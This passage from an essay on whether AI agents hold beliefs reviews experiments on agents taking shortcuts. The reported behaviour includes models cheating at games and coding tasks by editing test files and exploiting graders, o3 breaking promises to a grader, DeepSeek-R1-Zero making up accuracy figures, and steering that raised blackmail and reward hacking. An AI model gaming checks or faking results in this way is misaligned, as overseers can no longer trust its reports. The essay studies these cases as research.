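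GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro took hints when each one deducted few points, and cheated more as the deduction grew. When a hint deducted 11 points, a win with one hint left a total of −1, the same as a loss, and these models almost never took one. Smaller models such as o3-mini and gpt-oss-120b often still did. The three larger models were evidently taking account of how many points each option would bring, much as a rat presses a lever less for food it no longer wants. However, the instructions had made a high score the task itself, so the result shows that the models were sensitive to points but doesn't show that they were thinking about a grader behind the task.

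Some behavior in these games doesn't look calculated. o3 was more likely to cheat if it had earlier tried to read the opponent's code, even though the attempt always failed and gave it no useful information. GPT-5 showed no such effect. Gerson and Aditya compared games that continued from just before and just after the attempt, so the attempt itself seems to have made o3 more likely to cheat. An agent that weighed only advantages and disadvantages should have been equally likely to cheat in both cases.

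Results from Roth and colleagues are similarly mixed. Most models cheated more as the games got harder, as expected if they weigh cheating against the chance of an honest win. But telling them that their existence depended on winning had little effect, and Claude and Gemini models cheated less under such pressure. In a series of word games, a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again. It could have been acting out of habit or continuing in the style of its own earlier text. It could just as well have been sensibly reusing what it had learned, since a player who has found the file with the answers knows where to look next time.

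The safeguards that reduce cheating also differ between the companies' models. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end an impossible task by flagging it for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Making the test files read-only was particularly effective with Opus, which had cheated mostly by editing them. GPT-5 used a wider range of methods, so it could still cheat when the files were locked.

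GPT-5 and o3 therefore seem to have cheated largely because they had no acceptable way to stop, which fits an agent that compares its options. The option to flag a task made little difference to Opus, but this doesn't show that its cheating was a habit. An agent that weighed its options carefully but cared only about passing the tests would also ignore the flag, because flagging a task doesn't pass its tests.

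## Whether language agents act on what they represent

Most of the agents that took shortcuts in Thaman's benchmark could apparently have done the work honestly, so an agent may not use abilities it has. It may also not use information it has. An agent that walks into a wall may represent the wall in the wrong place, or it may represent the wall correctly and walk into it anyway. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these two failures in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*.

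### A maze in text

The agent was gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. It had to reach a goal in a nine-by-nine grid, shown as rows of text with letters for the agent, a key, a locked door and the goal. The door blocked the way, so the agent had to fetch the key first. Before each move, the model received the whole grid and a statement of whether it held the key, but no record of its earlier moves. It then wrote out its reasoning and chose to go up, down, left or right. The researchers collected 200 runs, with 3,194 moves in total.

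The best move from each of the grid's 142 possible states is easy to calculate, but it is harder to determine which state the model represents itself as being in. To estimate this, Okcu and colleagues asked the model direct questions, such as whether there was a wall to its left or what would happen if it moved left. They also trained probes on the network's activity just before and just after the reasoning to decode the agent's position, whether it held the key and whether the door was open.

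Before the reasoning, the probes were always right about the key and the door on states not used in their training. They identified the exact cell only 34.8% of the time but came within one step of it 95.5% of the time. After the reasoning, their accuracy fell to 89.5% for the key, 88.6% for the door, 13.1% for the exact cell, and 60.8% for coming within one step of it.

All this information was in the prompt, so reading it back shows only that the network encoded it. The vagueness about location is also only weak evidence that the model had lost track of its position, because a language model can look back at the grid at every step and may not need to store a precise position where the probes were reading.

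### Inferring what the agent values

Judging whether a move is inconsistent with a belief requires some view of the agent's goals. Okcu and colleagues inferred these goals with inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates values from choices. They gave each state a value and assumed that the model usually moves toward the neighboring state with the highest value. The probability of an action is proportional to e^*g*, where *g* is the value of the state it leads to. They then adjusted the values to fit the model's actual moves as well as possible.

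Suppose the probes give an 80% chance that the agent is in cell A and a 20% chance that it is in cell B. From A, going up leads to a state worth 10 and going right to one worth 4. From B, going up is worth 0 and going right is worth 5. On average, up is worth 8 and right is worth 4.2, so an agent that goes right loses 3.8, which is the belief-action gap. An agent that knew its cell would go up from A and right from B, for an average of 9. The agent can't be blamed for missing this extra 1, because that loss comes from uncertainty about its cell.

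For comparison, the researchers also made the model choose a move before it had done any reasoning.

| Average over | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap, all 3,194 moves | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Belief-action gap, 2,465 moves where the probes were right both times | 0.514 | 0.288 |
| Belief-action gap, 762 moves from states new to the probes | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Value of knowing the state, all moves | 0.214 | 0.314 |

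Reasoning brought the model's moves closer to those implied by its decoded belief, even though that belief became vaguer. A gap remained when the probes decoded the state exactly, so mistakes about the state can't fully explain bad moves.

The size of the gap is less reliable. On moves held back for testing, the inferred values predicted the model's choice 29.2% of the time before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. Values that predict so poorly are a weak basis for calling a move inconsistent. The researchers also fitted the values separately before and after reasoning, so part of the improvement may come from a better fit.

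Failed planning is another, more ordinary explanation for some of the gap. The model may have represented the state correctly and been pursuing the goal, but failed to work out which move led there. Similarly, someone looking at a printed maze can see every wall and still take a wrong turn, because finding the route takes work.

That explanation doesn't cover three cases in which the model moved into a wall, because avoiding the wall required no route-finding. When asked about the same grid, the model correctly answered that a wall blocked the direction it had chosen. Okcu and colleagues present these cases only as illustrations, and they asked the questions in separate runs, so the answer may not have been active when the model moved. People can also fail to use information they have. According to *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), people with certain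 clinical profiles can correctly identify what someone else believes but fail to use it to predict what that person will do.

### Transplanted reasoning and edited activity

The researchers interrupted the model's reasoning at many points in 1,276 decisions and made it choose a move, to see when it had settled on one. The probability of the move it eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. In the median decision, its preference stopped changing about halfway through. When the reasoning text announced a choice, the preference had nearly always settled before the announcement, typically by about 500 tokens (word fragments).

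Only 14 of 682 changes of preference came with a change in whether any of six reports about the current state was correct. But the grid stayed the same throughout, and the reports were already about 83% accurate, so there was little to correct. The model more likely revised its choice of route than its beliefs about the grid.

The researchers then combined the grid from one decision with the beginning of the reasoning from another in which the model had made a different move. Across 396 such pairs, the model gave the move that went with the reasoning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on how much of the reasoning they included, and gave the move that went with the grid only 0.13 to 0.17.

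This could still be belief-guided action. Reasoning often begins by restating the situation, so the borrowed text may have given the model a false belief about where it was, and the model then acted sensibly on that belief. Asking the model for its position after the transplant would help check this. In another experiment, though, the researchers added only a sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct. The model changed its choice every time if it had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time even at 0.95 or above. A neutral sentence changed the choice only 9.6% of the time. The sentence endorsing the second choice contained no fact about the grid, so its effect looks more like suggestibility.

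Edits to the network's activity had much less effect. The researchers edited a stretch of up to 12 tokens at the end of the reasoning so far, where a probe could measure how decided the model was. Adding a pattern associated with a particular move produced that move 3.6% of the time, no more often than adding a random pattern did. Replacing all the activity in that stretch with activity from another decision produced that decision's move at most 20.8% of the time. The edits to the Sokoban player's plan were far more effective.

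One likely reason is that the model could still read the grid and its own earlier reasoning, which the edits did not change. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports earlier work on the same model that fits this explanation. Researchers replaced the model's internal activity with activity from grids where the agent or the goal was elsewhere. The model's moves changed only when they did this in every layer at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the answer. Replacing everything the network has computed from the grid comes close to giving it a different grid.

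There is good evidence that gpt-oss-20b has information about its surroundings, and fair evidence that it acts consistently with that information. The evidence about what causes its moves is strong only for the written reasoning. Okcu and colleagues don't conclude from the failed edits that the model leaves the information unused, and they say that their measurements can't identify the cause of any particular failure. They use "belief" as a name for what they measured and don't claim that the model thinks as people do.

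### Behavior learned from people

In the earlier study, the researchers removed the door from some grids, which made the key useless. The agent rarely chose a bad move in these grids, but 75% of its bad moves took it toward the key, and it picked the key up in 17% of runs. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A person who had played such games might well go for the key too, so imitation is a serious rival to belief as an explanation of what language agents do.

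Philosophers have discussed this problem mainly for sentience, the capacity to feel. Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch describe it in an essay on the university news site YFile (2023). Scientists who study pain in animals look for markers such as tending a wound or giving up something valuable to avoid harm. No single marker is decisive, but when an animal shows many of them, pain becomes the best explanation. Andrews and Birch call it gaming when a system that feels nothing uses human data to produce behavior likely to persuade people that it feels, even if the system doesn't intend to deceive anyone. One of their examples is a robotic patient that grimaces when a trainee doctor presses on it, which only requires converting pressure into a facial expression. Once a system can produce a marker in this way, the marker is no longer evidence that the system feels. Crabs and octopuses don't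 learn from human data, so the markers they show are still evidence of pain.

Birch (2024), in *Testing for Sentience in AI*, explains why looking for more markers of sentience won't help with language models. A long list is useful because a creature without feelings is unlikely to show everything on it, but a language model has learned from text that describes the whole list. If it shows the markers, that could mean that it feels, or that it knows what people find persuasive and has the goal of persuading them. In an earlier interview, Undark's *The Ethical Puzzle of Sentient AI*, Birch described a simpler rival explanation, that the system has the goal of responding as a human would. He proposes looking beneath behavior for features of the computation that a system can't game.

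Andrews and Birch write about feeling, so extending the problem to belief is an inference, though much of it seems to carry over. A model trained on human records may look for keys where it left them, check that a door is locked, or turn back from a wrong road, just as people do. This would be good evidence of belief in an animal, but we would also expect it from a language model that only imitates people, and more examples of the same kind don't help to tell belief from imitation.

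The rival explanation that involves persuasion does not apply to belief in the same way. A system that uses what it knows about persuasion to persuade people might feel nothing, but it has a belief about people and acts on it. Only plain mimicry can explain an agent's behavior without any beliefs.

### Imitation in new situations

Plain mimicry also has trouble explaining what agents do in new situations. An agent that saw the keys go into the freezer may look there only because people in stories look where they saw things put, but to apply that pattern it has to supply the freezer as the location. Something in the agent must therefore vary with where the keys went and affect where it looks, which is a large part of what belief-guided action requires. Imitation is a weaker alternative to belief than to feeling as an explanation of behavior, because the robotic patient can grimace at the right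 moments without anything that plays the role of pain.

Shortcut learning is still a rival explanation if the situation is not new enough. An agent told that the keys are in the freezer might find them by going to the last place anyone mentioned. But that rule would send it to the drawer if someone had just remarked that the drawer was empty.

It may also be unclear whose belief the agent represents. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, notes that many philosophers now take seriously the idea that AI models have beliefs, but he is more skeptical of the evidence for functional pleasure and pain. He examines an Anthropic study that found activity patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 corresponding to emotions. Strengthening the pattern for desperation led to more blackmail and reward hacking. Yet the model used the same patterns for itself, for users and for characters in stories, and Williams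 argues that such studies don't adequately distinguish functional feelings from role-play. A probe that finds "the keys are in the freezer" might likewise have found a character's belief rather than the agent's own, so looking inside a network doesn't guarantee protection against gaming. Still, role-play casts more doubt on what the agent wants than on whether it has the information, because an agent that plays someone looking for keys, and keeps finding them, has to keep track of where they are.

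The most useful tests are those where human records give little guidance, because the environment is new, actions have unusual results, or success depends on a fact nobody has written down.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests how AI models adapt to novelty, using 135 small games that come without stated rules or goals. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the models often mistook a new game for one they knew, such as Tetris or Breakout, and then wasted moves on the wrong theory. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) describes the same danger, in which each further action reinforces a misleading expectation. One would expect such failures from imitation that has reached its limits.

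Opus finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while working on the false theory that a click teleported its character. The level was easy enough to finish despite this mistake. On the second level, which required pushing and matching shapes, Opus still relied on a version of the theory and failed. The same false belief explains both results, but this would not be apparent from a record of wins alone.

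Those scores are now out of date. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, all in November 2026. The earlier GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It kept notes on objects, rules and planned moves in its own shorthand. When it could run code, it wrote a program that modeled the enemies' patrols in one game and another that checked its predictions against its observations.

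An agent can't master a newly invented game by copying how people played it, because no human record contains its rules. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that researchers disagree about whether language models have world models, and that Yann LeCun has argued that models which generate text one piece at a time lack them in principle. Astra's notes and programs make LeCun's claim hard to maintain for the agent as a whole, even if part of its model of the game was in those files and not in the network. Astra scored 62.7% when it kept only its own notes between requests, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning, so many of its failures in the first setup probably came from losing information rather than from failing to act on it.

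The games are new, but players can evidently guess some of the rules from other games. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, compared people who thought aloud while playing 25 of the games with language agents playing the same ones. People correctly recognized 4.0% of the rules before first seeing them in operation, and five of the agents each recognized between 7.3% and 11.3%. Liu and colleagues recommend designing games that defy expectations from other games.

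Their study also bears on self-correction, which is easy to imitate in words. In 119 successful runs, agents accepted 593 false conclusions about the rules and later corrected 451 of them. People corrected 11 of 15. Because the researchers counted only successful runs, they probably left out many agents that stuck to their mistakes. Still, if a model had learned only how people sound when they change their minds, we would have no particular reason to expect it to arrive at the right rule, which depends on the game's code.

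Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, built a test that makes habit a less likely explanation. The agent first explores a small world. It then faces a changed version in which it must, for example, report when the rules changed or reach a given arrangement. Because exploration brings no reward that could strengthen a habit, the agent has to use what it learned about how the world works. The 517 human participants did much better than the five models. The test design is worth keeping, but the result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, given how fast ARC-AGI-3 scores rose afterwards.

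### Tests borrowed from the laboratory

Researchers have also given language models tests from animal laboratories. In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) had three models control a ball-shaped agent in a simulated arena. The 40 tasks included fetching food, remembering objects that had gone out of sight and using tools. The models completed some of the simplest tasks, but children aged 6 to 10 did better at all ten levels of difficulty. These results are poor evidence about what the models represented, because the models saw only one picture after each short script of movements and could turn past the food without seeing it.

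A test can also lose its value when researchers adapt it from animals to language models. Scientific American describes a study based on an experiment that measured how much electric shock it took to make hermit crabs leave their shells. In the language-model version, according to TechSpot, nine models played a text game for points, and some choices carried a penalty of pain or a reward of pleasure. Unlike a crab, a language model has read about countless people who gave up a gain to avoid being hurt, so the gaming problem fully applies.

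In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) gave agents three interchangeable groups of scheduling tools, only one of which worked reliably at any time. To succeed, an agent had to work out which group was reliable, a fact that no human record could supply. The reliable group changed silently during a 90-turn session, and the agents could notice this only from tools that failed. After one change, the reliable group was one that had never worked before. Psychologists use similar tests, in which people sort cards by a rule that changes without warning, or the experimenter reverses which of an animal's choices brings a reward.

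| Model | Turns without any call to the newly reliable group | Completed turns |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | 13% | 87% |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 34% | 66% |
| mimo-v2.5 | 39% | 60% |
| gemini-3.5-flash-lite | 57% | 39% |

Gemini, the weakest of the four, often settled into a routine that left out the only tools that worked, although its record of the session included the failures. GPT-5.5 usually called several groups of tools at once. This lowers its score on Ye's main measure, because only a small share of its calls went to the reliable group. But if extra calls carry no penalty, trying several tools is a sensible way to deal with uncertainty, and the low share doesn't show that the model had failed to notice which ones worked. Penalizing each call would help show whether it had noticed.

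Ye then told the agents to reuse whichever tool had worked most recently and to switch groups after a failure. On the main measure, which runs from 0 to 1, GPT-5.5 rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek from 0.38 to 0.74, while the other two hardly improved. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek could therefore track successes and failures once told how to respond to them, so lack of information does not explain their earlier behavior. Their improvement is weaker evidence that they believed a particular group had become reliable, because an agent can follow the instruction by looking only at its last result.

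## What the cases share and how they differ

In most of the cases so far, as in Ye's scheduling test, at least two explanations fit the record of success equally well. The table compares nine of these cases.

| Case | What success looked like | What the agent relied on | What happened when that changed | What the result points to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clever Hans | Correct answers to sums | The questioner's movements | With the questioner out of view, 6% correct | No belief about the sums |
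| Chicks in a runway | Walking up to food | A tendency to approach | When the cup retreated twice as far as they advanced, most chased it away | No belief about how walking changes the distance |
| Pong players | Winning almost every point | In many agents, the opponent's paddle | With the opponent hidden, play fell to about random level | No belief about the ball |
| CoinRun agent | Reaching the coin | Heading right | When the coin moved, it ran past | A different goal |
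| Boat racer | Outscoring human players | Targets that kept reappearing | OpenAI reported no such test | A different goal, created by a faulty score |
| KataGo | Beating the best human players | Estimates of which groups are safe | Against an attacker that built rings, it lost up to 97% of games | A working model of the task with a blind spot |
| Sokoban player | Solving puzzles | An internal plan of its moves | After edits to the plan, it usually took the route they marked | A working model of the task |
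| Late version of o3 | Finishing a coding job | What it had learned about its grader | When the grader favored honesty, broken promises fell from 87% to 9% | A belief about the evaluator |
| gpt-oss-20b in a text maze | Moving toward a goal | Largely its written reasoning | Given reasoning from another decision, it mostly made that decision's move | Information about the maze that may not control its moves |

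More than one verdict can apply to the same case. For example, o3 may have represented the coding job correctly while its information about the grader determined whether it kept its promise. Each verdict also concerns only one belief. A chick that doesn't represent how walking changes its distance from the food still registers where the food is.

### How the misreading arises

One reason observers are misled is that the cue and the fact coincide in the situations they watch. In ordinary Pong, an agent that follows the ball and one that follows the opponent's paddle look the same in almost every rally, so watching more rallies makes an observer more confident without helping to tell the two apart. Neuwirth and Riley ran into the problem because their exhibit needed an agent that could play against people.

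The observer then treats the score as a measure of success at the task. OpenAI did this when it assumed that points in the boat race would reflect finishing. The name of a test can encourage the same mistake. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) points out that researchers name benchmarks after the skills they hope to measure, such as "reading comprehension". When programs outscored people on these tests, headlines announced that computers were getting better than humans at reading, although programs could pass many of the tests using shortcuts. With newer benchmarks such as SWE-bench, people may likewise infer from a high score that an agent can repair software, even if it copied the repair from the project's history.

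Finally, the observer supplies the content of the belief. A CoinRun agent running to the right might be going for the coin, the wall or nothing in particular, and the observer picks the coin because they know what the game is about. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) make a similar criticism of a study of language models cheating at chess. The study counted unexpected moves as hacks because a model that makes one intentionally may be trying to confuse its opponent, but a bad move is unexpected too. Summerfield and colleagues do agree that o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its games, was hacking.

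They compare such research to attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. On first seeing a swan, the chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird", which looked like an invented name, but she might equally have been naming the water and then the bird. The psychologist Herb Terrace later studied recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted the right signs. He also asked whether the apes had simply learned that signing a lot brought food or tickling sooner.

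### Psychological words in AI

A programmer can supply the content before the program has run, through the names given to its parts. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, called names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL "wishful mnemonics". Someone who calls the main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what needed to be shown. McDermott advised calling it G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it implemented some part of understanding.

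The same exercise works on newer terms, such as the "belief-action gap" that Okcu and colleagues measured. If we call it G0034 instead, we are left with the difference between two averages, calculated from a probe's output and from values fitted to the model's moves. As Okcu and colleagues acknowledge, this is a gap between belief and action only if the probe is reading a belief.

Shevlin and Halina (2019), in *Apply rich psychological terms in AI with care*, worry about words such as "perception", "agency" and "theory of mind", which psychologists already dispute when describing animals. They don't object to "memory", which has its own established meaning in computing, or "learning", which is broad enough to cover machines. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states to others, and a common test for it involves false belief. Someone sees food go into one container and then leaves,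 another person moves the food to a different container, and the subject has to predict where the first person will look.

A network called ToMnet passed a test of this kind after training only on the behavior of simulated agents. But a rule about behavior is enough to pass, such as the rule that people go to the container where the food was put while they were present. Shevlin and Halina think this makes the result more interesting, because psychologists had suspected that reading behavior could be enough but couldn't show it in animals whose learning history they didn't fully know. They add that knowing how a program works doesn't settle which psychological words apply to it, since researchers still disagree about what underlies theory of mind in human adults.

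Later writers have developed this warning. One study reported that language models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary conversations, and concluded that the models often know when they are being evaluated. Summerfield and colleagues reply that a network can sort indoor from outdoor photographs without knowing whether its own computer is indoors. This objection applies less to the o3 experiment, because information about the grader changed what the model did and not just how it sorted examples. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) returns to McDermott's criticism and describes proposals to compare AI systems with tools, media or institutions instead of minds.

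Shevlin has since also defended some psychological descriptions. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, argues that people's ordinary practice gives some reason to attribute beliefs and desires to language models, though further evidence can defeat that reason. It calls for more caution about consciousness, which is more demanding to attribute. This is compatible with McDermott's exercise, because calling a variable G0034 removes an assumption but doesn't show that the variable has nothing to do with belief.

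### Denying a belief because a shortcut turned up

The opposite error is to find a shortcut and conclude that the agent has no relevant belief. The primatologist Frans de Waal used the word "anthropodenial" for dismissing an ability because it doesn't take a recognizably human form. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives the example of a child who fails a false-belief test because she doesn't understand the wording of the question. Psychologists distinguish her competence, the underlying ability, from her performance on the test.

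Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, complain that researchers apply this distinction almost entirely to language models' successes. Researchers readily doubt that a success shows competence, but rarely consider that a model may fail despite being competent. In one study, people did better than language models at matching verbs to their subjects across nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had received none. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

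A network can also contain both a shortcut and a general method. Millière and Rathkopf describe small networks that learned to add as on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2. The networks formed a general method, but answers memorized earlier in training interfered with it, so they did poorly on new sums until further training removed those answers. A tester who looked only at those failures would have wrongly concluded that the networks had no general method.

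A shortcut in one task does not show that an agent of the same design will use one elsewhere. Delfosse and colleagues used decision trees to show that a Pong agent relied on the opponent's paddle. But their trees for a skiing game showed an agent steering by its horizontal distance from a flag, as a sensible player would.

Some critics hold machines to a standard that people don't meet. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) borrows the term "anthropofabulation" for judging nonhumans against an inflated picture of human ability. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people readily answer "two", although the ark was Noah's, and nobody concludes from this that they have no beliefs about Noah. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that people and language models made similar mistakes in everyday reasoning. When people saw the same questions again, their accuracy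 was moderately consistent (a correlation of 0.60), so inattention doesn't fully explain their mistakes.

These excuses have limits. Grzankowski and colleagues imagine a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. The best explanation is that the student cheated or memorized the answers. In their view, a failure counts against an ability when lacking that ability is the best explanation for the failure. Anyone who blames an outside factor should therefore name one that an experimenter can remove, as the researcher who added examples to the prompt did. The blinders can't explain Clever Hans's failures, because he wore them in both conditions and still did well whenever he could see his questioner.

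People also often deny that language models have beliefs because of how the models were trained, usually by saying that a model "only predicts the next word". Grzankowski and colleagues answer that this and a psychological explanation can both be true. Predicting what follows "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic task, so a system trained to make such predictions may have learned arithmetic to do so. They concede that the objection is stronger for reports of conscious experience, since a model could learn to produce these from human descriptions without having any experiences.

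People can make either error when they interpret a model's scores. Suppose a model answers 97% of easy questions correctly on a single try, but only 86% when it must also answer four close variants of each question correctly. An admirer could take the 97% as proof that the model understands, and a critic could take the 86% as proof that it relies on shortcuts.

Occasional slips could explain the whole drop, so the lower figure doesn't by itself support the critic. A model with an independent 97% chance of success on each of the five versions would get all five right about 86% of the time. The case for shortcuts would be stronger if particular changes of wording reliably caused the failures. Errors in reading a picture would be weak evidence about the model's reasoning, because it may still reason well from what it has registered. They would be better evidence about whether it registers where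 things are.

### What each test can establish

The tests used in these cases support different conclusions, and a result from one can't always stand in for a result from another.

| Test | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Remove or move a cue | Whether success depended on that cue | Whether an unfamiliar scene caused a failure, or another cue explains a success |
| Simplify the task | That greater difficulty did not cause a failure | Which cue the agent used and what it was aiming at |
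| Search with an adversary | That a weakness exists, even one nobody suspected | How much it matters in ordinary conditions, and whether an unsuccessful search missed something |
| Change the goal or the grader | Whether the action depends on what the agent wants or expects to be rewarded | Whether the change also affected something else |
| Intervene inside the network | Whether a particular piece of information affects the action | Whether a failed edit was in the wrong place, or a successful one created an unnatural state |

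A researcher can only remove a cue they already suspect, but an adversary can find weaknesses that nobody suspected. This is how a trained attacker found KataGo's trouble with rings of stones, which years of self-play had not corrected. But the attacker looks for the worst case, so its wins are a poor measure of how well KataGo judges ordinary positions.

Changing the grader can give good evidence for a belief, but the test needs a harmless comparison. Summerfield and colleagues point out that models given conflicting instructions, such as to finish a series of problems and to shut down, may simply waver between them. They suggest testing the same kind of conflict in a harmless scenario, such as telling a model to recommend one dessert and then telling it that another is better. The o3 researchers' tests of harmless style choices served a similar purpose.

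Intervening inside a network is the most direct way to test what a piece of information does, but a failed edit is hard to interpret. Okcu and colleagues could predict how settled gpt-oss-20b's choice was from a place in the network where their edits had little effect. Their predictions reached a correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.64 for a baseline that used the length of the reasoning. Information can evidently be easy to read at a place where changing it has little effect on the choice. They also found 161 cases in which the model's preference shifted from a best move to a worse one. In 66 of these, all six of the model's reports about the current state stayed correct, so a mistake about those facts can't explain the shift.

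Interventions also depend on how well researchers can interpret a network. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) describes how his team at Google DeepMind stopped trying to understand networks completely and turned to more practical work that it can test on current models. He draws on a study of whether a Claude model detects that it is being evaluated, in which a simple method of steering the network's activity worked better than more complex ones.

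Anthropic describes one of its methods as turning Claude's thoughts into text. Renamed neutrally, as in McDermott's exercise, it is a system trained to produce English from patterns of activity. A fluent translation can be wrong, and a reader may still find it convincing because it sounds like something a person would think. Suppose the translation is "the grader never opens this file". Researchers could edit the activity until the translation changes to "the grader opens this file", then see whether the model stops putting made-up results in the file. If it did, that would be much better evidence that the translation described something the model was using.

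### Three theories of belief

Researchers could agree on every test result and still disagree about which agents have beliefs. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* notes that no theory of belief is universally accepted, though many would attribute beliefs to certain AI systems. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) survey the main theories, which can be applied to both the Pong player that follows the opponent's paddle and an agent that knowingly exploits its grader.

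On dispositional theories, believing something is tending to act in certain ways across many possible circumstances. In Robert Stalnaker's version, believing that it will rain means tending to act in ways that would satisfy your desires if it were going to rain. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note that even a simple reinforcement learner could have beliefs in this sense if it responded to changes in its surroundings in ways that promoted its goals.

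This makes the Pong player harder to classify than the table suggests. Perhaps it wants to return the ball and has a false belief about it, namely that the ball is always level with the opponent's paddle. An agent with that belief would go to the wrong height and miss when the opponent stands still, which fits the low scores. But the scores fit equally well if the player wants only to stay level with the opponent's paddle and has a true belief about where that paddle is. Bennett's requirement that beliefs vary with what the agent can sense counts somewhat against the first reading, because the ball was in plain view and seeing it at a different height from the paddle apparently changed nothing.

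Interpretive theories, associated with Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, attribute beliefs to an agent if its behavior would make sense for a rational agent with those beliefs and suitable desires. To avoid attributing beliefs to thermometers, Dennett requires that the attribution explain the behavior better than treating the thing as a physical system or an artifact does. The Pong player does badly by this standard, because "it knows where the ball is" explains only its wins, while "it moves level with the other paddle" also explains its losses.

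Representational theories treat a belief as an internal state of the agent. Jerry Fodor's version requires states that can be true or false, that have effects, and that mostly follow the generalizations of everyday psychology, such as that people look for things where they think those things are. In Delfosse and colleagues' readable agents, the distance between the paddles meets the first two conditions, because it is an internal value that can be wrong and that helps determine the move. It hardly meets the third, because it feeds into fixed movement rules and doesn't combine with different desires to produce different actions. At most, it would support attributing to the agent a belief about the paddles.

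The agent that exploits its grader has a stronger claim to having beliefs under all three theories. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, wrote that its checker never loaded the trained model, then made up accuracy figures. An interpretive theorist can explain the invented figures by a belief about the checker and would have trouble finding a simple rule that explains them equally well. A representational theorist can point to the written sentence, which could have been false and probably influenced what the agent did next. A dispositional theorist would want to know what the agent would have done if the checker had loaded the model.

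The o3 experiment provides that kind of comparison, because researchers reversed the grader's preference and the model's behavior changed with it. This is good evidence under dispositional and interpretive theories. It is less direct evidence under a representational theory, because the experiment didn't locate what in the network carries the information about the grader.

### Agents whose beliefs would be sentences in a file

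Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents have beliefs and desires on almost all the theories they consider. Their main example is a set of agents from 2023 that lived in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent had a written backstory and a memory file where the program recorded the agent's observations as English sentences. A language model rated which memories were important, drew general conclusions from them and wrote a plan for the day. One agent, described as wanting to plan a Valentine's Day party, invited all the other residents and asked them what activities they would like.

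On this view, the best candidate for an agent's belief that the party is on Valentine's Day is an English sentence in its memory file saying so. The sentence affects what the agent does, as a dispositional theory requires. The goal of holding a party explains a long list of conversations that would otherwise have little in common, as an interpretive theory requires. Because the sentence can be true or false and also affects behavior, it comes close to satisfying Fodor's conditions as well.

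If someone changed the date in the memory file and the agent then invited people for the new day, the sentence giving the date would be functioning partly as a belief. This test doesn't depend on the file's name, which a skeptic might call a wishful mnemonic because engineers can give a file any name they like.

*Are language models rational?* (2024) raises a harder objection. It grants that language models represent the world but argues that not every representation is a belief. A belief is mistaken if it is false, unlike a sentence in a novel or in a plan for what to do if it rains. So a stored sentence should count as a belief only if the agent corrects it in response to contrary evidence. GPT-6 Astra's checks on its own predictions and the corrections that Liu and colleagues counted in successful games are examples of this.

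How much more a system needs in order to have beliefs depends on how narrowly one defines belief. Grzankowski and colleagues mention that people typically feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts what they believe. If that discomfort is part of belief, a system without it has no beliefs, however well it corrects its mistakes. If choosing between actions according to context is enough, even a chess computer has beliefs. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that theories based closely on how human minds work may also exclude language agents. For the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, belief includes tendencies to have certain conscious experiences as well as to act and reason in certain ways. On his account, a language agent that acted and reasoned like a believer but experienced nothing would be a borderline case.
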